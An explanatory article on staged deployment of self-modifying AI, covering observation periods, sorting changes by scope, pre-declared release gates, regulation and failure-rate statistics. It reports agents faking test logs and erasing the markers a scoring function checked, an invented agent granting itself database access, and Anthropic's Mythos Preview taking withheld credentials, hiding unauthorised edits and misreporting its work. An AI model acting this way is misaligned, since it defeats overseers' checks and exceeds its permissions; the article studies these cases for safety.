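# Staged deployment of self-modifying AI: observation periods and added safeguards before new capabilities

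## What a pause before further self-modification is, and the case for it

Self-modification is any change that an AI system makes to its own prompts, tools, memory, code or weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behaviour), or to the model that will succeed it. Some AI systems can save notes that alter their later behaviour, rewrite the software they run on, produce data for their own further training, or help build the models that will replace them. Staged deployment is one way to manage such a system. Its developers deploy a tested version with further changes switched off, watch it for a set period, add safeguards, and then allow one more change.

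The idea of machines improving themselves goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that could design more capable successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two later designs that are relevant to whether to pause between modifications. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user, who read the results and removed bad rules by hand. The Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raised its expected utility. Today's self-modifying agents have no such proofs. They mostly keep a change because it scored well, but a change that scores well can still introduce a new fault.

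### Three forms of self-modification

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools, control code) that lets it carry out tasks. Changes to the scaffold are the simplest kind of self-modification. An agent can store a lesson from a failed task, write itself a new tool or reword its own instructions without changing the model's weights. Several coding agents, including a research system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, have revised their own control code and then scored better on benchmarks. Ren and colleagues judge scaffold changes to be typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself, as one would expect, since a developer can restore a folder of text files in minutes.

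A system can also take part in updating its own weights. It generates practice problems, attempts them and grades the answers, and a training process then adjusts the weights towards the answers that graded well. Researchers have built many such loops, and the gains can carry over to other tasks, which is usually not true of a saved note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that learning during deployment had not reached the leading models at scale by January 2026. Updating the weights while people are using the system would also be harder to undo than changing an agent's memory. A developer can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. Reloading the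 old weights works, but it also erases everything useful the system has learned since.

The third form is a model that helps build its successor. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company's engineers merged. Anthropic also gave Claude-based agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each team closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

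No developer has reported full recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each improved system helps make the next one without human involvement. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, called fully autonomous self-evolution an aspiration rather than the norm. Anthropic wrote of its own work, "We are not there yet." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same on 30 November 2026 and added that models could become capable of full recursive self-improvement in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

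A pause is unnecessary when an agent corrects its answer halfway through a task and keeps nothing afterwards, because only that answer has changed. Gao and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if it starts at least some of its learning itself and its changes come from its own experience, persist, and affect later behaviour. Of these criteria, persistence matters most in deciding whether to pause, because a lasting change can affect the next one.

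Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, put this into notation. Let Sₜ be the state of the system at round t: its weights, its scaffold, and the computers and software it runs on. An updater proposes candidate changes on the basis of recent experience. An evaluator guides the choice of one of them, Δₜ, and the system commits it:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

A pause blocks the last step, so S does not change. The updater may go on proposing changes, and developers may learn a good deal from reading them. A pause can fail if the system can still edit the evaluator or the updater, so the freeze has to cover those parts as well as the weights and the prompts.

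### One cycle, with an invented coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its billing software. The agent reads the code, runs the tests and proposes repairs. It can also load scripts from a shared library of "skills", which are short scripts saved from past repairs. So far only engineers have added skills to the library, and the company would like the agent to add them too.

The engineers begin with gates, which are tests with pass marks set in advance. The agent must repair a given share of sample bugs without altering any security checks, even when disabling one would make a repair easier. Once it passes, the engineers record its exact weights, prompts, tools, library contents and permissions. Nobody may change any part of this frozen version during the observation period.

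The agent then works on real bugs with self-modification off. It can read the library but not write to it. When it tries to save a skill, the software records the proposal in a log that no later task can load.

The company has decided to observe 2,000 repairs, however many days that takes. Exposure is the amount of use observed, counted here in tasks. Suppose that in nine of those repairs the agent made a failing test pass by granting itself wider access to the customer database. The patches worked and no customer complained. Six of the nine workarounds also appear in the log as general-purpose skills that the agent would have kept.

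The engineers then lock down the system by narrowing what the agent can reach and securing what remains. They remove the credential that allowed the wider access and change the scoring so that a repair that exceeds the agent's permissions counts as a failure, however well the code runs. Because these changes alter the version under test, the engineers run the gates again.

The engineers wait until now to enable one new permission, which lets the agent add skills to the library if an engineer approves each entry. Every other option, such as letting the agent reword its own instructions or training the model on its past repairs, stays off. The change creates a new version with a new record, and the count of repairs restarts from zero. If the new permission causes trouble, the engineers can return the system to the earlier recorded version (a rollback).

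### Four arguments for waiting

A safety test provides evidence about the version tested. A changed version needs fresh evidence if the changes can alter safety-relevant behaviour in ways the old results don't predict. This seems true of changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's refusals and skills are stored in the same weights, and nothing protects one from updates to the other. In its thought experiment, a coding assistant learns from user satisfaction. Users who push back against a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, without anyone having attacked it. Gong and colleagues cite studies of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as a reason to test capability and safety separately, since a model can gain in one and lose in the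 other. They consider it an open question whether protections survive a long series of mixed updates. For changes to a scaffold, the need for fresh evidence depends on the edit. Correcting a spelling in a prompt is unlikely to matter, while adding a memory may matter a great deal.

On its own, this argument supports another round of tests, which might take an afternoon. It supports a longer wait only if some faults escape the tests and appear in real use, as the database workaround did.

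The argument from inheritance assumes that uncaught faults pass from version to version, and that removing them early takes less work than removing them late. Gong and colleagues compare two agents that discover the same way to bypass permissions. One uses it once and doesn't store it, while the other stores it as a skill, earns a high score for it and uses it again. A model trained on those later workflows may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the original skill would not remove it from the new model.

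There is some evidence that faults can pass from one model to another. In experiments on "subliminal learning", models picked up traits from data generated by another model, even though the traits were not explicit in the data. Other experiments have shown hidden behaviours surviving later safety training. Gong and colleagues caution that such studies need not show faults building up over rounds of self-improvement, and that the same failure in several descendants may have a shared cause instead of a common ancestor. Anthropic says that today's rare cases of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) could compound as models build their successors, but also that models might prove well enough aligned to find new solutions. Nobody has yet observed this compounding over a long run of successors. The other half of the premise, that faults are hard to undo, is easier to accept.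 Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that automated research could compromise the AI supply chain in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert", for instance if agents plant unwanted goals in the large volumes of training data they write.

Waiting also gives people time to study and repair a system. Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance work that falls behind fast-changing capabilities. Developers may be unable to test and install new protections before the next risk arrives, and governments may not know that they need to respond. In April 2025, when the paper appeared, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies were using internally. There are signs of the lag inside companies as well. Anthropic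 reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become a new bottleneck. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, though they are a fairer measure of how much there is to review.

This argument holds only if changes arrive faster than people can understand them and people use the pause to catch up. The second condition can easily fail, for example if nobody reads the logs. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a pause of a few weeks will not produce a secure data centre or a new inspection law. It may be enough to investigate one version, fix the problems found and make an informed decision about the next change. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should improve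 itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues observe that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, but an observation period at least gives the person approving a change a record to base the decision on.

Pausing between changes also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. If the company had given its agent a writable library, a retrained model and internet access in the same week, a sudden rise in permission violations could have come from any of the three or a combination. Enabling one at a time narrows the search. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the same difficulty in systems that learn continually, where harm might stem from the original training, later learning or the interaction between them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a related case for small steps in April 2023, in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted on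 his blog. He suggested that developers could release successive checkpoints of a single training run, producing a continuum of slightly better systems instead of infrequent major upgrades. He presented this as a safety opportunity and did not spell out the link to finding causes, but neighbouring checkpoints differ less than successive model generations do, so the cause of a new problem should be easier to trace.

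Pausing between changes assumes that the effects of one change will appear before the next is made, and that everything else will stay roughly the same in the meantime. Either assumption can fail, because users bring new kinds of work, other software gets updated, and a slow fault may surface two versions later. Changes can also interact. A writable memory may do no harm until the agent gains internet access and begins to store instructions it found on a web page. Engineers would correctly identify internet access as the trigger, but part of the cause would be the memory permission they had already approved as safe. Making one change at a time shortens the search for a cause but doesn't guarantee that engineers will find the right one.

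### Systems that cannot stop learning

The procedure assumes that self-modification can be switched off, which may not be possible in some designs. If a system works by running thinking procedures that it has itself evolved, or by revising an internal picture of the world with every observation, stopping those changes would stop the system. In a broad enough sense, even learning a fact is self-modification, since the system behaves differently afterwards. A ban might also fail because an agent that cannot edit its code, but can read and write to a memory, could store instructions there and follow them later, with much the same effect as editing its code.

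The objection also has a commercial side. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant frozen in January, which has not learned about a library released in March and repeats a mistake on a customer's code however often the customer corrects it. The Initiative describes the pressure towards systems that learn in use as immense. A developer who keeps an agent frozen for long is selling a worse product than a rival who does not.

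The best reply is that a developer can permit some learning without permitting all of it. Gong and colleagues distinguish how long a change lasts, what it may affect, and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention, and a developer can restrict each of these separately. An agent's memory can be cleared after each task, kept for a single customer, or shared with all customers after a person has reviewed it. It can hold facts about a codebase but no executable scripts. Gong and colleagues mention an experimental system, MemTX, that separates writing a memory from accepting it as a belief and records where each memory came from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests something similar at the level of design, with "stable" parts that carry safety behaviour, "plastic" parts that learn, and a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state before a new evaluation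 starts automatically.

The reply seems good enough for the agents now in common use, because their weights already stay fixed between releases and their memory sits in files that a developer can lock. The reply is much weaker for a system that updates its weights as it works, because nobody has a proven way to isolate the safety-relevant part, and the Initiative regards none of its proposals as fully developed. By observing such a system, developers would learn about a range of nearby versions, and only while the drift limit held. If they could not set a limit, staged deployment would not help them, and they would have to decide whether to deploy the system at all.

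### Waiting periods and general halts

During an observation period, people use a frozen version of the system while developers watch it. A waiting period bars the developer, for a set time after training a new model, from using that model for research that makes later models more capable. The developer may use the model for other work in the meantime, and a waiting period alone doesn't require anyone to monitor it. In November 2026, after the nonprofit evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, Anthropic announced a waiting period of 14 days.

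A company can pause an agent's changes to itself without pausing the use of new models in capability research, or the reverse. It could keep its coding agent frozen for months while its researchers used the same underlying model every day to train the next one. It could also keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks while agents built on that model went on rewriting their own memories. Both pauses differ from staged release, in which a lab opens a model to wider and wider groups of outside users. In an early variant of staged release, OpenAI published larger and larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over the course of 2019.

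A general halt would stop all companies from developing more capable models. For such a halt to be credible, Anthropic says, several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, be able to verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts the halt, what ends it and who judges. One lab could stop alone at once, but in Anthropic's view that would accomplish much less and mainly change which lab leads. An observation period needs no such coordination, because a developer can impose one on its own system immediately. It also gives up fewer of the benefits of AI progress. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* warns that slowing AI in general could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. It also raises the hope that, with preparation, society might manage the risks of automated AI research while capabilities advance faster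 and spread more widely than they do today.

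## Choosing which changes must wait and testing the version to be frozen

If the company in the billing example restarted its count of 2,000 repairs every time someone corrected a typo in a prompt, its observation period might never end. It needs a rule that allows some changes after an automatic test and holds others for a full observation period. Gong and colleagues propose scaling safeguards to how much of the system a change affects, how long it lasts and how far it could spread. A developer should also consider how completely it could undo the change.

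### Sorting changes by scope, persistence and reversibility

A change's scope is what it can affect, which has little to do with the length of the edit. One new prompt line telling the agent to stop asking for confirmation affects every later task, while a 500-line tool for formatting dates affects hardly anything. Changes to the process that produces or approves other changes have the widest scope. Gong and colleagues compare a coding agent that keeps an unsafe repair skill with one that rewrites its procedure for admitting skills to skip the security checks. The unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but the rewritten procedure can let in any number of unsafe skills.

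Persistence ranges from a note that disappears when the task ends to a habit that survives in later models. Reversibility depends on the effects of a change as well as on the change itself. Gong and colleagues give the example of an AI controller for a power grid, where restoring the old controller does not stop a cascade of failures that the new one has already set off. Similarly, engineers can remove an email tool from an agent in seconds but cannot recall the emails it sent.

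Here is one way to sort six common changes by these criteria.

| Change | What it can affect | How hard it is to undo | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Every task that uses the prompt | Easy: restore the old text | Automatic gate, unless the edit touches permissions or safety instructions |
| Stored memory | Tasks that retrieve it, and anything built on it | Easy at first, harder once other memories or skills depend on it | Automatic gate for facts about one customer; observation before memories become shared or executable |
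| New tool | Whatever the tool's permissions reach | Easy to remove, but its past actions may be permanent | Automatic gate if it only reads data the agent could already see; otherwise observation |
| Rewritten evaluator | Every later change that it approves | Easy to restore, but everything it approved needs checking again | Human approval and observation, with the old evaluator still running for comparison |
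| Weight update | Potentially any behaviour | Reloading old weights also discards what the model has learned since | Full observation |
| Use in training a successor | The successor and models built from it | May require training the successor again | Full observation before the model contributes |

For changes to an agent's memory, it helps to distinguish permission to make a kind of change from each change made under it. When the billing company first lets its agent write to the shared library, it should observe the result for a full period. If that goes well, an automatic gate may be enough for most individual entries. Without this distinction, the company would have to either start a new observation period for every saved note or check none of them.

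A gate also needs a fair comparison between the old version and the new one. Gong and colleagues write the change in risk as

Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*)

where r is the measured rate of one kind of harm, such as permission violations, and J\* and E\* are an evaluator and a test environment that stay the same for both versions. A positive result means that the measured risk has gone up. If the engineers replaced the evaluator along with the agent, a stricter evaluator could make an unchanged agent look worse, and a laxer one could hide a real decline. Gong and colleagues recommend measuring different harms separately and stating how many tasks each figure rests on.

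Even an evaluator that never changes can make a system riskier. Suppose, as Gong and colleagues do, that a system proposes two updates equally often, one with a harmful-action rate of 10% and the other with a rate of 30%. The average rate across proposals is 20%. If the evaluator always picks the riskier update, perhaps because that update finishes more tasks, selection adds ten percentage points. Developers can only measure this effect if they keep and test the rejected updates too.

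### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known self-modifying coding agent works roughly by selection on score alone. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single simple agent, which had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent could rewrite its own code, but the language model behind it stayed frozen, and it could not change the procedure for choosing which agents to develop further.

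Each round begins with an agent chosen from an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, though every agent has some chance. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten that check whether it can still edit code. It enters the archive if it compiles and has kept that ability. It does not have to outscore its parent, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

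Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a form of peer review. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made all the modifications without benefiting from them, and another that kept no archive. Both did worse, so the self-improvement and the archive each seem to have contributed.

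Zhang and colleagues ran all of this in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) under human oversight, and kept a traceable record of the modifications. These precautions were sensible for an experiment, and the changes were easy to reverse because the archive held the earlier versions. But versions were admitted to the archive based only on their ability. A version that solved more tasks by ignoring a security check could have been admitted and passed that behavior on to later versions.

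Sakana AI, a company whose researchers worked on the project, described a related failure when it announced the system in May 2025. Some agents had claimed to run software tests they never ran, and had faked logs showing that the tests passed. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts with a function that checked for markers recording genuine tool use. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and the function reported success. The researchers caught this by inspecting the agent's changes.

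The agent had changed the record that the scoring function read, but not the function itself. A developer who sorts changes by file would probably have classed this as a minor logging edit. It belongs in the same category as the rewritten evaluators, as does any change to the evidence an evaluator relies on.

### Gates declared in advance

Developers can also weaken a gate by choosing the test after they have seen what a new feature does well. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes writing the test first. Each release gate is a specific claim that a measurement could disprove, and a computer determines whether the system passes. Every change must also pass all the earlier gates again.

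Soni applies the method to Antahkarana, an open runtime (software that runs AI agents and controls what they do). Six rules, or invariants, must hold however many features the runtime gains. The two that matter most for self-modification govern actions and policy changes. Every real-world action must pass through one checkpoint, the "control ring", which issues a single-use token for each action it approves. The system may make its own policy stricter without approval, but only a person can make it looser. The other four rules require a tamper-evident record of every decision, checks that work on fingerprints of data instead of the data itself, no runtime overhead from features that are switched off, and tests written before code.

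The gates are ordered so that each makes the next safer to attempt. A system that revises its own policy comes last, because its developers must first be able to reconstruct its decisions, resist attacks on it and stop it.

| Gate | Claim | Soni's result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Engineers can reconstruct any past decision from the logs and restore earlier baselines in under a second | Replay and rollback both worked |
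| G8 | Instructions planted by an attacker never cause a real action | The runtime blocked 432 of 432 attacks |
| G9 | The control ring can learn from feedback without loosening itself | Missed detections fell from 50%, 58% and 67% to zero on three test sets, with no false alarms |
| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent in a fleet within one time step | No agent acted after the stop |
| G11 | Customers sharing the platform cannot read each other's data, and tampering with the audit log shows | Decryption failed across customers, and the check located the altered record |
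| G12 | No action bypasses the control ring, and the system can adopt a change to its own policy | No bypass in any of 291 states; the system adopted one stricter rule |

Much less of this is machine-checked than the table might suggest. For G12, Soni built a simplified model of how the runtime coordinates its actions and had a program examine all 291 reachable states. The program confirmed that no action happens without a valid token, that a stopped agent takes no further action and that no token works twice. Soni also broke the model on purpose in three ways to make sure that the checker could detect faults, and it found them in 4, 8 and 5 steps. This is good practice, because a checker that missed every fault would also report that the model has no faults.

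The results for G8 and G9 are measurements on particular attacks and test sets, as are those of a later experiment in which a small model improved its own accuracy from 20% to 70%. In that experiment, the gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. Neither kind of evidence covers the component that scores how risky an action is. If that component rates a harmful action as safe, the control ring will issue a token and the agent will act, even though every invariant in the model still holds. Soni acknowledges this limit, and also that all the results come from his own tests. He planned an outside challenge but had not completed it when the paper appeared.

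Soni reports that the invariants on action safety never had to change over six further releases, during which the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three features without needing a new invariant, which suggests that the method doesn't have to become more laborious with every feature.

The rule about stricter policies is the most useful idea here for a developer sorting changes, because it considers whether a change tightens or loosens a policy. In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59. The change passed the tests and took effect without a human decision. Raising the threshold would have required a human decision. The runtime determines whether a change is stricter or looser, regardless of how the proposal describes it. It also limits the self-improving part to a format that can express only policy rules,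 so a proposal cannot refer to the tests used to evaluate it.

Stricter rules are not always safer, though. A lower threshold produces more notifications, and people who receive too many stop reading them. A rule that blocks a whole category of actions could also block an urgent repair. Automatic tightening seems reasonable for small adjustments, provided someone checks how well the whole system is working.

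### Why no gate can judge every change

Zhang and colleagues call it impossible in practice to prove that a modification will be beneficial without restrictive assumptions about the system. Even an extra testing tool can make a coding agent worse if the tool confuses the underlying model.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, also limits what admission tests can do. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never exceeding its permissions. A test can still be sound, meaning that it never admits an unsafe change, if only by rejecting every change. But nobody has a sound test that would also admit a useful share of arbitrary rewrites to a modern agent, whose behaviour depends on a neural network as well as on code.

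The theorem does not rule out proofs about narrower kinds of change. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) studies a toy agent that repairs small logical programs, with permissions that state which parts of a program it may edit. In the larger of two versions, an agent that learned from its failed attempts needed about 10 checks on average to find a repair, against 1,094 for an agent that tried candidates blindly, but both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. Narrowing the permissions, by contrast, left only 81 tasks with a solution, however the agent searched. Lu proves that certain tasks cannot be solved until the permissions change.

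A benchmark score could rise because a change makes the agent better at finding solutions it was already allowed to use, or because the change allows new ones. A developer should therefore check which of these happened. In Lu's setting, only allowing new solutions moves the boundary, so only changes that do this would need a long observation period.

Lu's experiment involves no neural network, and the program enforces its permissions perfectly. But real agents' permissions have gaps, and an agent that gets better at searching gets better at finding them. The billing agent found one when it granted itself wider access to the database. An increase in ability can therefore justify an observation period even if nobody has changed the permissions.

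### Many small steps or a few large ones

Besides making faults easier to trace, small steps keep old evidence relevant. Anthropic relied partly on such evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. It believed its earlier models could not reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use, so the absence of warning signs was some reason to trust its training methods. But the new model was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier releases had been of theirs, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives this argument less weight than before, though still some. A large step therefore requires more new evidence.

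One argument against small steps is that they take longer. If the billing agent makes 50 repairs a day, observing 2,000 repairs takes 40 days. Observing ten changes separately would therefore take 400 days, compared with 40 for all ten in one bundle. A company facing that delay may well shorten the observation periods or start skipping them.

Small steps can also add up to a large change that nobody approved. Suppose a gate cannot reliably detect an increase of half a percentage point in permission violations. Twenty steps of that size could raise the rate by ten points without any of them failing the gate. The engineers can guard against this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, and by limiting the total change. Harmful combinations, such as writable memory with internet access, would still be a risk.

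Frequent testing also raises the chance that an unsafe version will pass. If a gate passes an unsafe version 5% of the time and a system submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine can produce 20 candidates quickly. Lu proposes an error budget for the whole run, with fresh tests for each comparison and an allowance for the difference between tests and real use.

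A workable compromise is to bundle changes that have each passed an automatic gate, then test the bundle and observe it once. Changes to permissions, evaluators or weights should come one at a time. Bundling makes faults somewhat harder to trace, but engineers can still roll back the whole bundle, which by definition contains the changes that are easiest to reverse.

Weight updates fit this compromise badly, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour far outside that task. Developers therefore have to judge the size of a weight update by testing the model's behaviour, since the number of training examples is a poor guide.

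### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use an early version of a model once tests during training suggested that it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a new step before internal release. For 24 hours, the company restricted the first usable version to a small group of testers and kept it out of internal tools that let a model act on its own, such as its coding agent Claude Code. The company worried that a misaligned model could damage its systems from the inside.

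Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through many simulated situations, and one variant of this audit suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Other assessments tested for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities and for skill at evading safeguards. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, and security experts tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the team's combined recommendation before they lifted the restriction. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

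The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent harmful goals. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning outside its written thoughts, and it sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by inventing steps it had not completed or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong.

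Much worse behaviour appeared once employees were using the model, and Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during this internal deployment. Early versions searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Another found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic believes these were reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks, with no hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions, and the company adjusted the training several times in response.

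Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only through monitored internal use, and gives several reasons. The worst incidents tended to occur in long sessions, which its automated auditor has difficulty imitating. They were also rare, so finding them takes a great many sessions. Keeping the group of testers small made the review safer but reduced the variety of work the model was given. The 24-hour limit led the team to focus on the most blatant failures, and the team had not rehearsed its tests on an earlier version.

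More hours of testing would have solved only part of this problem. Anthropic reports that early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At that rate, 10,000 interactions would contain fewer than 0.1 cases on average, which is one reason the length of an observation period should depend on exposure. A day of testing can still be worthwhile, because it would probably catch a model that readily helped to steal its own weights before anyone gave it more access. Passing such a test can be a condition for starting observation, but the Mythos Preview case is good evidence that the test cannot replace observation.

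Anthropic concluded that the review was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. It is unclear whether the company did so for the next model in the line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, has an extensive alignment assessment but no section heading for a review before internal use. The company may have carried out a review without giving it its own section.

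### Legal rules for changes planned in advance

Medical device regulators had to sort changes in a similar way before AI labs did. A hospital's image-reading software may improve with new data, but in the United States a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

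The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changes have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. The manufacturer should not release an update that fails its tests. The plan can cover updates that software installs automatically, but changing the plan itself will generally require a new submission. This resembles the distinction between approving a kind of change and approving each instance, and it prevents updates from changing the rules for future updates.

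The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 43 does not count changes as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

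The schemes differ in who judges the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it, while the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Such a provider could therefore describe its planned changes too broadly and face no outside objection until something went wrong. Both schemes work best when a developer can say beforehand what will change and how to test it. That is realistic for retraining an image reader on scans from a new hospital, but much harder for an agent that devises its own new features. The developer can fix in advance which files the agent may edit and which tests it must pass, but cannot describe the edit.

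## How long to observe

When a developer cannot describe an agent's next edit in advance, the best available evidence is how the current version behaves in use. The amount of evidence depends mainly on how much work the agent does under observation. In 14 days, an agent that makes 50 repairs a day completes 700, while one that makes 2,000 a day completes 28,000. If a fault affects one repair in 5,000, the slower agent would probably not show it in that time, but the busier one almost certainly would.

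Suppose the maker of the billing agent supplies the same frozen version to 40 companies that each give it about 50 repairs a day. The maker can then observe about 2,000 repairs a day. The maker counts a repair as a serious fault if the agent exceeds its permissions during it.

### What to count

Tasks are a good unit of exposure if each carries roughly the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a failure rate per flight may make more sense than one per hour. For an agent, hours or actions may be the better unit, because a thousand five-minute tasks would reveal little about faults that appear mainly in long sessions, as Mythos Preview's worst faults did.

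A developer can build up exposure faster by running many copies at once or by replaying old tasks at high speed. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered such accelerated testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that it helps only with slow systems that engineers can test quickly. They add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. An agent's developer could likewise run three million repairs in a weekend but not review them.

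Some faults also take calendar time to appear. If the billing software closes its accounts on the last day of the month, an observation period from the 3rd to the 17th will miss the closing, no matter how many repairs the period includes.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a repair contains a serious fault. Assume for now that p is the same for every repair, that the repairs are independent of one another, and that the maker notices every serious fault. The probability of n repairs in a row without one is then

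(1 − p)ⁿ

A clean run is very unlikely if p is large and quite likely if p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here are the bounds it gives for the billing agent, along with the number of serious faults we would expect in 10 million later repairs if the true rate were at the bound.

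| Days without a serious fault | Repairs | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Faults in 10 million later repairs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 28,000 | 1 in 9,300 | about 1,070 |
| 60 | 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 250 |
| 365 | 730,000 | 1 in 243,000 | 41 |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The bound is the highest fault rate that the clean run leaves reasonably plausible, and the actual rate may be far lower or even zero. Fourteen clean days are therefore compatible with about a thousand serious faults in the next 10 million repairs. The maker would have to decide whether it could accept that many, which would depend on the kind of fault, since badly formatted invoices would be a nuisance but unauthorised changes to customer databases might put the company out of business.

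To bring the last column below one fault, the maker would need 30 million clean repairs, three times the 10 million it wants to make. No observation period can give that much assurance when later use will far exceed the use observed.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of missing a known kind of fault. If the billing agent broke a rule and hid it in 1 in 100,000 repairs, the maximum rate Anthropic gave for early versions of Mythos Preview, 14 days of observation would have about a 76% chance of missing the behaviour. The maker would need to observe 300,000 repairs, which would take 150 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

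If one serious fault appears, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and with two faults to 6.3. One fault in 28,000 repairs thus gives a bound of about 1 in 5,900. This bound holds only if the maker planned in advance to observe 28,000 repairs whatever happened.

### Missed faults

Monitors, whether people or software, miss some faults. If a monitor catches each serious fault with probability s, the chance that it reports nothing in n repairs is (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(sn). A monitor that catches half the faults doubles the bound to about 1 in 4,700. The maker would have to observe for 28 days instead of 14 to get back to 1 in 9,300.

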